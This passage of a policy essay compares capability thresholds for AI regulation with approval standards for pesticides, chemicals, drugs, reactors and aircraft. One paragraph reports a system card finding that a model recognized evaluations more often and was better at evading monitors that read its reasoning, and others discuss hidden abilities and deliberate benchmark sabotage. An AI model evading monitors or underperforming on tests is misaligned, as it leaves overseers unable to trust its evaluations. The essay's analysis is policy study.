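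The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through the bill section by section in *RTFB*. He supported its basic design, in which monitoring and safety requirements increase as models cross capability thresholds, but thought 10^24 FLOP was too low. I find the low number easier to defend, because crossing it led only to registration and testing. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-32B would have entered the medium tier, although they fall below the European and American compute thresholds.

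The monthly test was stricter than a true 80% threshold, because a model with a lower success rate could reach 80% by chance. On a benchmark of 200 questions, a model with a true success rate of 76% has about an 11% chance of scoring 80% or more in any one month. If testers used fresh questions each time, it would have about a 74% chance of doing so at least once in a year, without having improved. The risk would be higher for a developer whose model had to stay below 80% on several benchmarks every month. Requiring a second test before training stopped would remove most of these false alarms.

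Mowshowitz found it odd that developers had to state a model's final benchmark scores before training it. The bill also offered a fast track for products such as weather forecasting, search engines and image generators. Mowshowitz objected that this exempted a system because of its intended use, when the danger depends on its abilities. He quotes another reader, Jules Robins, who gave the example of a powerful model built to predict supply and demand. To do that well, the model might have to learn much else about the world.

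The top tier was undefined, so nobody could tell whether its threshold would be far too high or far too low. The agency had to review the high-concern thresholds every year and correct any that were inadequate, but Mowshowitz noted that it had no duty to relax one that was no longer necessary. The July FRONTIER text does the reverse, letting an official raise thresholds but not lower them. Another clause let the agency reissue a rule that Congress had rejected, provided the agency changed one material threshold or consequence by at least 20%. That clause would have made a congressional veto easy to get around, and Mowshowitz wanted it removed.

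### Fixed and moving lines

The high-concern tier contained both absolute thresholds, which are set at a dangerous ability and stay fixed as models improve, and relative thresholds, which are set at the frontier and move with the best models.

President Trump's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), leaves this choice to officials. It directs the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) to decide when a model counts as a "covered frontier model", using classified tests of its cyber abilities. Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not define "covered frontier model".

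The Center for American Progress uses a relative definition, covering models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Those words do not appear in the order. Koessler and colleagues trace almost the same wording to the British government, which used "today's" in 2023 and dropped it in 2024. The word would matter in a statute, because a court could read "today's most advanced models" as those that existed when the law passed, and the threshold would then stay fixed as models improved.

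The framework that officials finished in August reportedly contains both kinds of test. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed-source models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art".

To see how these thresholds work, suppose five developers each release one model a year, and a score of 60 on some test marks the start of serious danger. The best model scores 60 in the first year, and the top score rises by 10 points a year. The other four models trail it by 3, 8, 12 and 20 points.

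| Year | Scores | Models at 60 or above | Models within 5 points of the best | Models meeting both tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60, 57, 52, 48, 40 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 70, 67, 62, 58, 50 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 80, 77, 72, 68, 60 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

The absolute threshold covers every developer by the third year, so the regulator's workload grows. The relative threshold, like a compute threshold that moves with the frontier, keeps the caseload at two models. In the third year, however, it excludes three models that are at least as dangerous as the one that caused alarm in the first year.

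The model bill required a model to meet only one of its two tests, so it would have covered all five models in the third year. If Axios's description is accurate, the August framework requires a model to meet both, which would cover only two. I think requiring only one is better because it covers known dangers as well as the newest, least understood models.

A relative threshold also depends on which models count as the best. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* counted seven frontier models when it was published, and noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were limiting access to their latest models because of their cyber abilities. A smaller company would struggle to know whether its model matched one it couldn't use.

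Secrecy makes it harder for developers to plan around a threshold. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that officials would share the classified threshold with developers only "as appropriate", although companies wanted to know early whether models in development would be covered. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that only a handful of companies attended a briefing, and that there was concern among smaller laboratories that the framework would favor closed models with government approval. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed the framework's coverage as unknown to the public.

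Regulators can keep the test questions secret, so that developers can't train a model on the answers, and still disclose that a threshold exists and where it is set. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the detailed tests classified while publishing a compute or capability screen that officials update over time. A developer could then at least find out whether it faced a review.

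### Who decides that a model has crossed

Developers wrote most of the capability thresholds now in use and apply them to their own models. In mid-2024, Koessler and colleagues counted three companies with policies that set such thresholds: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) had scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

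Lawmakers have since built on these policies. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to explain how they define and assess their capability thresholds, but lets them decide where to set them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies that sign the European Union's code must use risk tiers with built-in safety margins to judge whether a model's risks are acceptable before they proceed.

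As of early December 2026, the developer still normally decides whether its model has crossed a capability threshold. Under the framework OpenAI adopted in April 2025, an internal safety group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. The NSA director decides only whether a model falls under the voluntary federal framework. The external auditors whom the White House has told developers to hire by 31 December could check the developer's decision, depending on whether they can run their own tests or only review the company's.

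Companies can be cautious when they assess their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for biological and chemical weapons. But a company can also change what it must do when a model crosses a threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which covers policies from 2025, lists promises to halt deployment or development if dangerous abilities appear before the safeguards are ready. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its unilateral promise to pause training in that situation.

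Companies also measure different things. Meta's framework requires the company to act only when a model has every ability needed for a particular attack, while OpenAI or Anthropic may act when it has only some of them. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* points out that similar models could therefore be paused at one company and sold at another. If an attack had four steps and a model could perform three, Meta's rule would not require the company to act, even though a skilled attacker might easily perform the fourth.

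A federal statute could set common tests. OpenAI proposed federal rules in 2026, but the Institute for Security and Technology found that the proposal gave far more detail on how federal law would override state laws than on measurement methods or thresholds.

### Why a test can give the wrong score

Weak elicitation, the failure to draw out a model's full ability, makes a dangerous model look safer than it is. In an extreme case, Nvidia reported raising Claude Opus 5 from 30% to a perfect score on the public tasks of the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3 by changing only the harness, the software that gives a model its instructions, tools and memory (Linford, 2026, *Nvidia's open harness moves the frontier to everyone*). Engineers can tune a harness to tasks they have already seen, so the gain on new tasks may be smaller. Even so, a regulator who tested the model with the weaker harness would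 have badly underestimated what a determined user could get from it.

In its template for companies not yet at the frontier, METR has testers try several harnesses, train the model to use tools, and read its transcripts for simple mistakes that hide an ability. A model stays below the template's general threshold only if it scores under every listed benchmark figure. METR set those figures conservatively below the best results of the time, which leaves room for elicitation to improve after release.

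A benchmark becomes saturated when leading models get nearly everything right. An agency can still use it to clear weak models, because a model that fails easy tasks probably can't do hard ones, but can't use it to distinguish a barely dangerous model from a far more dangerous one. Many small models now score above 80% on tests that were difficult for the best models in early 2024. An agency that had kept the model bill's 80% trigger without replacing its benchmarks could now be requiring permits for ordinary products.

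Models may also recognize that they are being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reported more signs than before that the model recognized when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. These findings make a low score weaker evidence of safety, particularly for a model that has something to gain from one. They do not establish that Astra hid any abilities, because a model can recognize a test without deliberately failing it.

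### What a safety margin costs

A regulator can allow for such errors by lowering the threshold, but a lower threshold also covers more harmless models. Suppose an agency tests 100 models, and a model is dangerous if its true score, the one perfect elicitation would produce, is 70 or higher. Twenty models have a true score of 75, forty have 65 and forty have 55. The agency's tests underestimate the true score by an average of 5 points, with a standard deviation of 5 points.

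| Line drawn at | Dangerous models missed, of 20 | Harmless models sent to review, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 10 | 1 |
| 65 | 3 | 6 |
| 60 | 0.5 | 21 |
| 55 | Under 0.1 | 40 |

With no margin, the agency misses half of the dangerous models. With a 5-point margin, it catches about seven more and does fewer than six additional needless reviews, which is clearly worthwhile if a missed model could do serious harm. Each further widening of the margin adds more needless reviews per dangerous model caught. Lowering the line from 60 to 55 adds 19 needless reviews and catches fewer than 0.5 additional dangerous models on average, or about 45 extra reviews for each one caught.

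Better tests can reduce both errors. If the agency halved the standard deviation and kept the line at 65, it would miss 0.5 dangerous models instead of 3 and needlessly review 1 harmless model instead of 6. It might do this by running more tasks or using several independent teams.

The table assumes the tests underestimate every model by about the same amount. No reasonable margin would cover a 70-point gap like the one in the Nvidia example. A margin would also fail if the most capable models were the best at hiding their abilities, since the error would then be largest for the models the agency most needed to identify.

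### When a developer lowers the score

A capability threshold gives developers a reason to make their models less capable in dangerous areas. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, showed in October 2026 that this is possible. It removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The failure rate doubled, but the model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over the previous model, which had scored 33%.

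The change would have taken the model out of review if the threshold had been 85%. Under the model bill's 80% threshold, it would still have needed a permit, because its score was one point above the limit.

The bill made it a misdemeanor to intentionally sabotage a benchmark score to avoid scrutiny, and Mowshowitz argued that this should be a felony. Moonshot's case looks different because the company announced what it had done and had no American review to avoid. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the federal framework relies on voluntary cooperation and does not restrict open models after their release.

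However, Moonshot published the model's weights in November, so anyone with enough computing power can train it further on the material the company left out. A regulator should therefore test an open model after an inexpensive attempt to restore the missing skill, and compare that second score with the threshold. If a few thousand dollars of fine-tuning brought Kimi back to 90%, the lower original score would not justify a lighter review, but the regulator should take it into account if restoring the skill took months of work and a large training run.

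## How laws for drugs, pesticides, chemicals, reactors and aircraft weigh cost against benefit

Once a product crosses the threshold for review, the approval standard determines which facts the reviewer may consider. Suppose a new substance would save its users $100 million a year and give cancer to a few of the workers who handle it. If the substance is a pesticide, American law requires the reviewer to weigh the savings against the cancers. If it is an industrial solvent, the reviewer must ignore the savings. If it is a drug, the reviewer considers its effects on patients' health but not the money it saves.

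The laws for reactors and aircraft require a minimum level of safety regardless of cost. For reactors, cost matters only for improvements beyond that level. An airliner's manufacturer must show that a catastrophic failure is almost impossible, even if a lower standard would make tickets cheaper.

| Product | What can count in its favor | When money counts | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|---|
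| Pesticides (US) | Economic, social and environmental benefits | Throughout, except for residues in food | The applicant, that the risks are reasonable |
| Chemicals of very high concern (EU) | Socio-economic benefits | Throughout, if the risk is not adequately controlled | The applicant, that benefits outweigh risks and no suitable alternative exists |
| Drugs and high-risk devices (US) | Benefits to patients' health | Never | The applicant, that the product is safe and works |
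| New industrial chemicals (US) | Low risk only | Never, when judging the risk | The regulator must reach a finding before manufacture starts |
| Reactors (US) | Safety only, up to the required level | Only above that level | The applicant for a licence; the regulator for most later upgrades |
| Airliners (US) | Safety only | Only when the regulator writes the rules | The manufacturer, that the design meets the rules |

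### Pesticides

A company can't sell a pesticide in the United States until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) registers it under the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA). The applicant must show, as EPA explains, that normal use "will not generally cause unreasonable adverse effects on the environment". The Act defines these as unreasonable risks to people or the environment, "taking into account the economic, social, and environmental costs and benefits". EPA therefore weighs benefits such as a saved harvest against harms such as damage to a neighbor's orchard. The test for residues in food is stricter: since 1996 EPA has had to find a reasonable certainty that they will do no harm, and with narrow exceptions it can't weigh that requirement against farmers' profits.

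The applicant pays for studies of toxicity, residues, and what happens to the chemical in soil and water. Evidence of benefit is often more limited. The Act lets EPA waive proof that a pesticide works, and for most farm products EPA does not ask to see the data, on the theory that farmers will stop buying products that don't work. EPA also has options between approval and refusal. According to a Purdue University guide, the agency considers ways to reduce a pesticide's risk before it resorts to cancellation. For instance, it might require protective clothing or an unsprayed strip along the edge of a field.

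EPA's handling of dicamba, a weedkiller that can evaporate and drift onto other farms, shows how the balancing can go wrong. In 2016 the agency allowed farmers to spray it over soybeans and cotton engineered to survive it, and in October 2018 it renewed the permission. A federal appeals court threw out the renewal in 2020 in *Nat'l Family Farm Coalition v. USEPA*. The judges found that EPA had refused to estimate the damage drifting dicamba had done, and had called that damage "potential" and "alleged" when the record showed it was substantial and undisputed. They also found that EPA had ignored the likelihood that farmers would not follow the label's complicated instructions.

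Two of the other omissions show how broadly FIFRA defines a cost, since neither concerns toxicity. Farmers who feared damage from their neighbors' dicamba had a reason to buy the resistant seed themselves, which could reduce competition in the seed market. The disputes were also dividing farming communities. According to *Catch the Drift* (Kimbrell 2021), the court treated this "strife and dissension" as a social cost that EPA should have weighed.

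The court decided that EPA had not properly weighed dicamba's harms against its benefits, but did not decide that the harms were greater. EPA approved the use again later in 2020. A court in Arizona struck down that approval in 2024 on procedural grounds, and in February 2026 EPA approved the use for two more growing seasons with tighter limits.

*Fixing EPA's Pesticide Approval Process*, by the environmental group NRDC, accuses EPA of repeatedly overstating benefits to farmers while discounting harms to people, bees and water. NRDC campaigns against many pesticides, but the dicamba ruling supports its complaint in at least one important case. An older National Academies study argued that explicitly comparing risks and benefits may instead give health risks too much weight, because people are reluctant to set them against "mere economic gains".

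Lester, writing in *Ecology Law Quarterly*, objects that EPA gives too little weight to alternatives when deciding whether a harmful pesticide may be sold. EPA can fairly reply that FIFRA forbids it to refuse a pesticide merely for being inessential, or to prefer one acceptable product over another, even when one is safer. EPA can still treat a pesticide as less beneficial when farmers have other options.

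### Hazardous chemicals in Europe

Under the European Union's REACH regulation, companies need authorisation from the European Commission to use a substance on the regulation's list of especially hazardous chemicals. If an applicant shows that it adequately controls the risk, the Commission must grant authorisation. Otherwise, the applicant must show that "socio-economic benefits outweigh the risk to human health or the environment" and that no suitable alternative substance or technology exists. For some chemicals, including carcinogens with no known safe dose, applicants must always meet this second test.

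This second route was meant for hard cases but has become the usual one. According to ClientEarth's *Socio-economic assessment and REACH authorisation* (2021), the great majority of applications can't demonstrate adequate control. The applicant writes an analysis of what society would gain from continued use, including the jobs and production that would be lost after a refusal. One committee of the European Chemicals Agency assesses the risks and another assesses the economics before the Commission decides.

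In October 2014 the two committees gave opinions on an application from companies that recycled soft PVC containing DEHP, a plasticizer that can damage fertility. The risk committee found that the companies had not shown they adequately controlled the risk to workers. The economic committee also found deficiencies in the companies' analysis, but concluded that the Commission could still grant authorisation, based partly on a qualitative assessment of the benefits. The Commission granted it in 2016.

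*Lost at SEA*, by the Swedish nonprofit ChemSec, criticizes this reliance on an analysis written by the applicant. ChemSec, which campaigns against hazardous chemicals, argues elsewhere that the Commission granted authorisations even when alternatives existed, and that this rewards the companies slowest to change and punishes those that invested in safer products. Applicants answer that a substitute can exist without being practical for them. The regulation partly supports them, since it requires the Commission to consider whether an alternative is technically and economically feasible for the applicant.

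The EU's General Court clarified the burden of proof in 2019, when it annulled an authorisation for lead chromate pigments. Sweden had argued that safer paints were already on the market. Unlike an American pesticide maker, the applicant must prove that no alternatives exist. The court held that if this remains uncertain after the Commission has examined the evidence, the Commission must refuse authorisation.

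Weighing costs against benefits case by case takes a lot of work when hundreds of companies use the same substance. In 2025 the European Chemicals Agency proposed replacing individual authorisations for chromium(VI) compounds, which many metal-plating firms use, with common limits on exposure and emissions.

### Drugs and high-risk devices

The FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its risks only in terms of health. It must refuse a drug if the tests "do not show that such drug is safe", or if there is no "substantial evidence" that it works. The applicant must supply that evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations", which usually means randomized trials. No drug is perfectly safe, so in practice the FDA asks whether a drug's benefits justify its risks for the patients who would take it. It can approve a treatment for advanced cancer despite side effects that would be unacceptable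 in a hay fever pill.

For high-risk medical devices, such as heart valves, the law explicitly requires the FDA to weigh "any probable benefit to health" against "any probable risk of injury or illness". In 2015 the FDA approved an implant that treats obesity by blocking signals along a nerve to the stomach. In the trial, treated patients lost 8.5 percentage points more of their excess weight than the control group did. The trial's target was 10 points, but the FDA approved the implant anyway, partly because a survey had found that some patients would accept the risks of surgery for that amount of weight loss.

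Congress told the FDA in 2012 to use a structured framework for drug decisions. Reviewers fill in a table on the disease, the existing treatments, the drug's benefits, and its risks and how to manage them. For each subject, they separate the evidence and its uncertainties from their conclusions. The FDA's decision on natalizumab, a multiple sclerosis drug, predates the framework but shows how its parts fit together.

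| Subject | Natalizumab in 2006 |
|---|---|
| The disease | Multiple sclerosis, which often leads to lasting disability |
| Existing treatments | Drugs that reduced relapses by about a third |
| Benefit | About two-thirds fewer relapses than a placebo |
| Risk | A brain infection, often fatal, in about 1 of every 1,000 trial patients |
| Managing the risk | Sale only through a program that registers and monitors patients |

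The manufacturer had suspended sales in 2005, three months after approval, when the infections were discovered. The FDA allowed the drug back on the market in June 2006 with the monitoring program. The framework alone would not have produced that decision, because it has no rule for how many prevented relapses outweigh one fatal infection.

Critics of the framework object that two reviewers can fill in the same table and reach opposite conclusions. Essentially this happened in 2021 with the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. None of the FDA's eleven outside advisers had voted to accept the more favorable of the two main trials as primary evidence that the drug worked, but the agency approved it because it removed a protein from the brain. The FDA has defended qualitative review by arguing that a single score would hide the judgments behind it. That defense is fair if the agency explains those judgments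 well.

The FDA could not consider the price of aducanumab, initially about $56,000 a year, when it approved the drug. Medicare then largely limited coverage to patients in clinical trials. American drug law thus leaves insurers to weigh cost after approval, and someone who can pay privately may still buy a drug that is poor value.

Price has recently begun to affect how quickly the FDA reviews a drug. In 2025 the agency created a voucher that promises some companies a decision within one or two months, and affordability became one of the grounds for granting it. The voucher does not change the approval standard. In February 2026 the FDA's leaders said that they would by default require one well-controlled trial instead of two for a new drug, along with other supporting evidence. This changes the amount of proof required, and a single trial is more likely than two to be wrong by chance.

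### New industrial chemicals

Before a company manufactures a new industrial chemical in the United States, it must notify EPA under the Toxic Substances Control Act. Since Congress amended the Act in 2016, EPA has had to decide whether the chemical presents an unreasonable risk "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors". The company may proceed without restrictions only if EPA finds that the chemical is "not likely" to present such a risk. If the evidence is insufficient, EPA must issue an order that restricts the chemical until the company provides more evidence.

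The original law of 1976 worked much more like the 1938 drug law. A company gave 90 days' notice and could start production if EPA did not act. The agency made a formal finding on only about a fifth of the notices. EPA also had to take economic considerations into account when deciding whether a risk was "unreasonable". In 1991 a federal appeals court overturned EPA's ban on most uses of asbestos, in part because the agency had not shown that a ban was the least burdensome way to reduce the danger. Although asbestos was not a new substance, the ruling discouraged EPA from using the law for decades.

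EPA must now approve each new chemical, but Congress did not require companies to run a standard set of safety tests. Many notices contain no toxicity data. In those cases, EPA's scientists estimate the hazard using data on chemicals with similar structures, and estimate exposure from how the company plans to make and use the substance. EPA therefore does much of the work of establishing the risk. A drug company has to provide far more evidence than a chemical company does.

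A dispute over plastic containers shows how much excluding cost can matter. Inhance, a US company, treats containers with fluorine gas to stop fuel and pesticides from leaking through the plastic. EPA found that the treatment created PFOA, a toxic and very long-lasting chemical, and in December 2023 it ordered the company to stop. Inhance said the order would put it out of business. In March 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that EPA had used the wrong part of the law, because a process Inhance had used for about 40 years was not a "significant new use". EPA would have to proceed under the rules for existing chemicals, which still require it to judge risk without regard to cost but to consider costs when it chooses a restriction.

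Manufacturers complain that reviews take too long and that reviewers assume the worst about exposure. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2023 that EPA had completed fewer than a tenth of its reviews within the 90 days the law allows. A standard that excludes benefits can also protect older, more dangerous products. If a new solvent would cause two cases of cancer a year but replace one that causes twenty, a reviewer who looks only at the new solvent may restrict it while the old one stays on sale.

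Defenders of the 2016 law reply that before it, many chemicals went on the market with almost no evidence about their safety. EPA can also allow a chemical with conditions, such as ventilation or a limit on releases to water, instead of refusing it. Such conditions address part of the manufacturers' complaint, but they don't let EPA count the harm a chemical would prevent by replacing a worse one.

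### Reactors and "adequate protection"

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors under a law that requires "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". This standard allows some risk, and neither Congress nor the NRC has defined it by a single number. The NRC writes detailed regulations and presumes that a plant that complies with them is adequately safe. An applicant must use engineering analyses, test results and studies of possible accidents to show that its plant complies.

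In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), the D.C. Circuit settled whether cost can affect this judgment. The case was about backfits, safety changes that the NRC orders at a plant it has already licensed. A 1970 NRC rule allowed a backfit if it gave "substantial, additional protection", but few people were satisfied with it. The commission that investigated the 1979 Three Mile Island accident found that the rule had not made the NRC look systematically at whether older plants needed improving. An NRC task force complained in 1985 that backfits had cost consumers billions of dollars and might in some instances have reduced safety.

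The NRC responded in 1985 with a rule that a backfit's benefits must justify its costs. The agency exempted backfits needed for adequate protection, but said in its explanation of the rule that the cost test would apply if it adopted a new interpretation of what adequate protection required. For example, if a new study had found that earthquakes near a plant could be twice as strong as its designers had assumed, the NRC could have considered the cost of stronger supports when deciding whether adequate protection required them.

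The Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, argued that the law never allowed the NRC to consider cost in backfitting. The court disagreed but still struck down the rule. Under the court's reading, the NRC must decide what adequate protection requires and impose it "regardless of costs". The NRC may also order improvements beyond that level, and for those it can use a strict cost-benefit test.

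The NRC rewrote the rule in 1988 to say that cost may not be considered in ensuring, defining or redefining adequate protection. The union sued again, and the same court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the new version in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1989). According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989), the court found the rule valid on its face because the NRC had cleared up the ambiguities.

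eCFR's *§ 50.109 Backfitting*, as in force in July 2026, still follows this design. For an ordinary backfit, the NRC must find "a substantial increase in the overall protection" of the public and show that this increase justifies the cost. It considers factors such as the change in accident risk, workers' exposure to radiation, and the cost of shutting the plant during the work. It can skip the test if a plant has broken an existing rule or needs the change for adequate protection. An applicant therefore has to show that a new plant is safe enough, but once the NRC grants a licence, it generally has to make the case for changing the approved design.

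After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, the NRC applied these rules to reactor vents. In March 2012 it ordered reactors of a similar type to have reliable vents for relieving pressure before the fuel melts. It treated these as necessary for adequate protection, so cost did not matter. In 2013 it required vents that would also work after the fuel had begun to melt, and justified them as a substantial improvement worth the cost. NRC staff had also recommended filters to trap radioactive material leaving the vents, at about $16 million per reactor. The benefits that staff could quantify did not justify the cost of the filters, so they also relied on benefits they could not quantify. The commissioners decided in 2015 not to require the filters.

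Cost is irrelevant if the NRC classifies a measure as necessary for adequate protection, but it can be decisive if the agency classifies the same measure as an extra. This classification can matter more than the cost-benefit calculation for extras, and critics object that the NRC makes it case by case. The NRC has long answered that no formula can capture adequate protection and that engineers need to judge each danger on its facts. The rule limits this discretion slightly by requiring the NRC to document its reasons whenever it uses an exception. But a commission under pressure to save money could still decide that fewer measures are necessary, and a court would find that hard to second-guess.

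### The price of a unit of radiation dose

To compare a safety measure with its cost, the NRC puts a dollar value on each person-rem that the measure prevents. A person-rem is one rem of radiation dose to one person, or a tenth of a rem to each of ten people. The NRC calculates the figure by multiplying the value of a statistical life by the estimated risk of serious harm per person-rem. The value of a statistical life is an estimate of what a large group of people would together pay to avoid one expected death among them. In 1995 the NRC set it at $3 million and the risk at 7.3 in 10,000:

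$3,000,000 × 0.00073 = $2,190, which the NRC rounded to $2,000

The NRC later raised the value of a life to $9 million and lowered its estimate of the risk to about 5.8 in 10,000. Multiplying the two gives about $5,200 per person-rem, in 2014 dollars.

Suppose a reactor has a 2 in 100,000 chance each year of an accident that would expose the surrounding population to a total of 5 million person-rem. A filter would prevent 90% of that dose:

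- Expected dose prevented each year: 0.00002 × 5,000,000 × 0.9 = 90 person-rem
- Value each year: 90 × $5,200 = $468,000
- Value over 25 years: $11.7 million

If the filter costs $10 million, it appears worthwhile. But agencies usually give less weight to later benefits. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the 25 years of benefits are worth about $8.1 million today, which is less than the filter costs. Counting the homes and farmland it would save from contamination might make it worthwhile again. The result also depends heavily on the estimated chance of an accident. If that were 4 in 100,000, the health benefit alone would be worth about $16 million after discounting.

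### What the nuclear regulator changed in 2025 and 2026

The statutory standard for reactors is the same as in 1987, but the NRC is changing many of the rules under it. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to revise its regulations (Executive Order 14300). The order's goal is to raise American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050.

The most disputed proposal would remove ALARA, a principle that requires licensees to keep radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" even below the legal limits. ALARA assumes that every extra bit of radiation adds proportionally to the risk of cancer, with no safe dose. In its July 2026 proposal, the NRC said that this assumption can lead to excessive caution at low doses, and that ALARA leaves too much to inspectors' opinions. Licensees would instead have duties that depend on the expected dose. They would have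 to train workers who might receive more than 0.1 rem a year and monitor individual doses above 0.5 rem, according to AIP, a federation of physics societies. The occupational limit is 5 rem.

Below the limit, a licensee could refuse a protective measure because it costs too much. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the licensee could compare the price of shielding, extra workers or robots with a reasonable value for the dose avoided, and the NRC gives $5,200 per person-rem as an example. Shielding that spared ten workers 0.2 rem each would prevent 2 person-rem, worth $10,400, so the licensee could reject it if it cost $25,000.

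ALARA already allowed licensees to consider cost, since it requires only what is reasonable. The proposal would replace a general duty to look for improvements with a price above which a licensee can stop. Its use of the $5,200 figure is also awkward, because that figure assumes every person-rem carries the same risk, even when it is made up of tiny doses spread over many people, and the NRC now doubts that assumption. If very small doses are less harmful than assumed, preventing them should be worth less than $5,200 per person-rem.

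NRC Chairman Ho Nieh denied that the agency was lowering its standards, telling reporters, "We're just removing the ambiguity" (McDermott 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power*). He said that the exposure limits for workers and the public would stay the same. The proposal does keep the basic figures, but it makes them more flexible. Workers could exceed some annual limits if their total over several years stayed low enough, and the NRC could allow exceptions to the public limits in individual cases.

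Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists wanted the NRC to improve ALARA rather than abolish it. He was particularly concerned about the standard for radioactive emissions, which Fortune (2026) reported would rise from 10 to 25 millirem a year for a hypothetical person living at a plant's boundary. The general limit for the public is 100 millirem a year, and a chest X-ray gives about 10. By the NRC's risk estimate, the change would raise that person's added yearly risk of fatal cancer from about 1 in 170,000 to 1 in 70,000. The NRC replied that real doses would be far lower, because people live farther away and air and water dilute the emissions.

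The direct savings look small. The NRC estimated them at $9.5 million a year for industry, spread across power plants, hospitals and every other licensee, and about $1 million for federal and state regulators. The case for the change therefore depends mostly on benefits the NRC did not quantify. Nieh, for example, expected designers of small reactors to move faster with clearer requirements. In July the agency expected to finish the rule within months.

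The NRC has also dropped a safety measure because it went beyond the required level. Since 2009, designers of new reactors had needed to assess what would happen if a large airliner hit the plant. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC moves forward with sunset of aircraft impact assessment rule* (2026) reports the NRC's reasoning that the requirement had never been necessary "for adequate protection". Some commenters objected that this left aircraft crashes to a rule about natural disasters, and the NRC answered that the other rule covered much more than natural events. The court's two levels made this change easier, because the NRC was free to remove a measure it had never been required to impose.

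Most of the other changes affect procedure and evidence:

- In March 2026 the NRC finished a new licensing framework that it expects to reduce reviews to 18 months or less and perhaps halve application costs, according to Nuclear Engineering International.
- On 1 July it proposed a much broader revision of reactor licensing, 553 pages long by the count in Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The NRC put the savings at up to $1.86 billion, and Nieh said the proposal removed "unnecessary conservatism", as Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) reported.
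- In October it allowed companies to reuse test data from reactors built for the Departments of Energy and War. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) notes that applicants must still comply with every NRC requirement and identify any difference in design or site that could affect safety.
- Later that month it set schedules for hearings in which the public contests a licence. Most should finish in about a year, and Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) says that the standards for obtaining a licence stay the same.

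Reusing relevant data can save time without making a mistaken approval more likely. Faster schedules are riskier if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lacks the staff to meet them, because a reviewer who runs out of time may accept weaker evidence even though the legal standard has not changed.

### Aircraft and the one-in-a-billion limit

The FAA certifies a new aircraft design when the manufacturer shows that it meets the agency's safety rules. For airliners, one of these rules requires each catastrophic failure to be "extremely improbable", which FAA guidance interprets as a chance of about one in a billion per flight hour. The FAA considers costs and benefits when it writes such a rule but not when it applies the rule to a particular design, so a manufacturer can't justify a slightly riskier aircraft by showing that it would burn less fuel.

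The number comes from old accident records. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, and assumed that an aircraft might have about 100 different ways to fail catastrophically:

1 in 1,000,000 × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000

Manufacturers cannot prove through test flights that a failure will happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need more than three centuries to fly that many hours. Engineers instead measure how often individual parts fail and calculate how often several would fail together. If each of two flight computers fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, which is a tenth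 of the permitted rate.

The calculation is wrong if one fault can disable both computers. If 1 in every 100 computer failures comes from a software error that the two share, they will fail together about once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times as often as the limit allows. Reviewers therefore need to examine whether backup systems are independent, as well as how reliable each part is.

Boeing's estimate of the risk from the 787's batteries proved wrong. Boeing had calculated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. This target was looser than the one for losing the aircraft because smoke from a battery is less serious. In January 2013 it happened twice within two weeks, when the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. If Boeing's figure had been right, the chance of two such events by then would have been about 1 in 20,000. The FAA grounded the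 aircraft and approved a redesigned battery in April.

The main complaint about this standard is that it can make a guess look like a measurement. Its strictest limit also applies only to failures that someone has classified as catastrophic, a weakness the 737 MAX crashes exposed. Boeing had classified a false activation of the aircraft's automatic nose-down system as less serious because it assumed pilots would quickly recognize and correct the problem. A single faulty sensor could therefore trigger the system.

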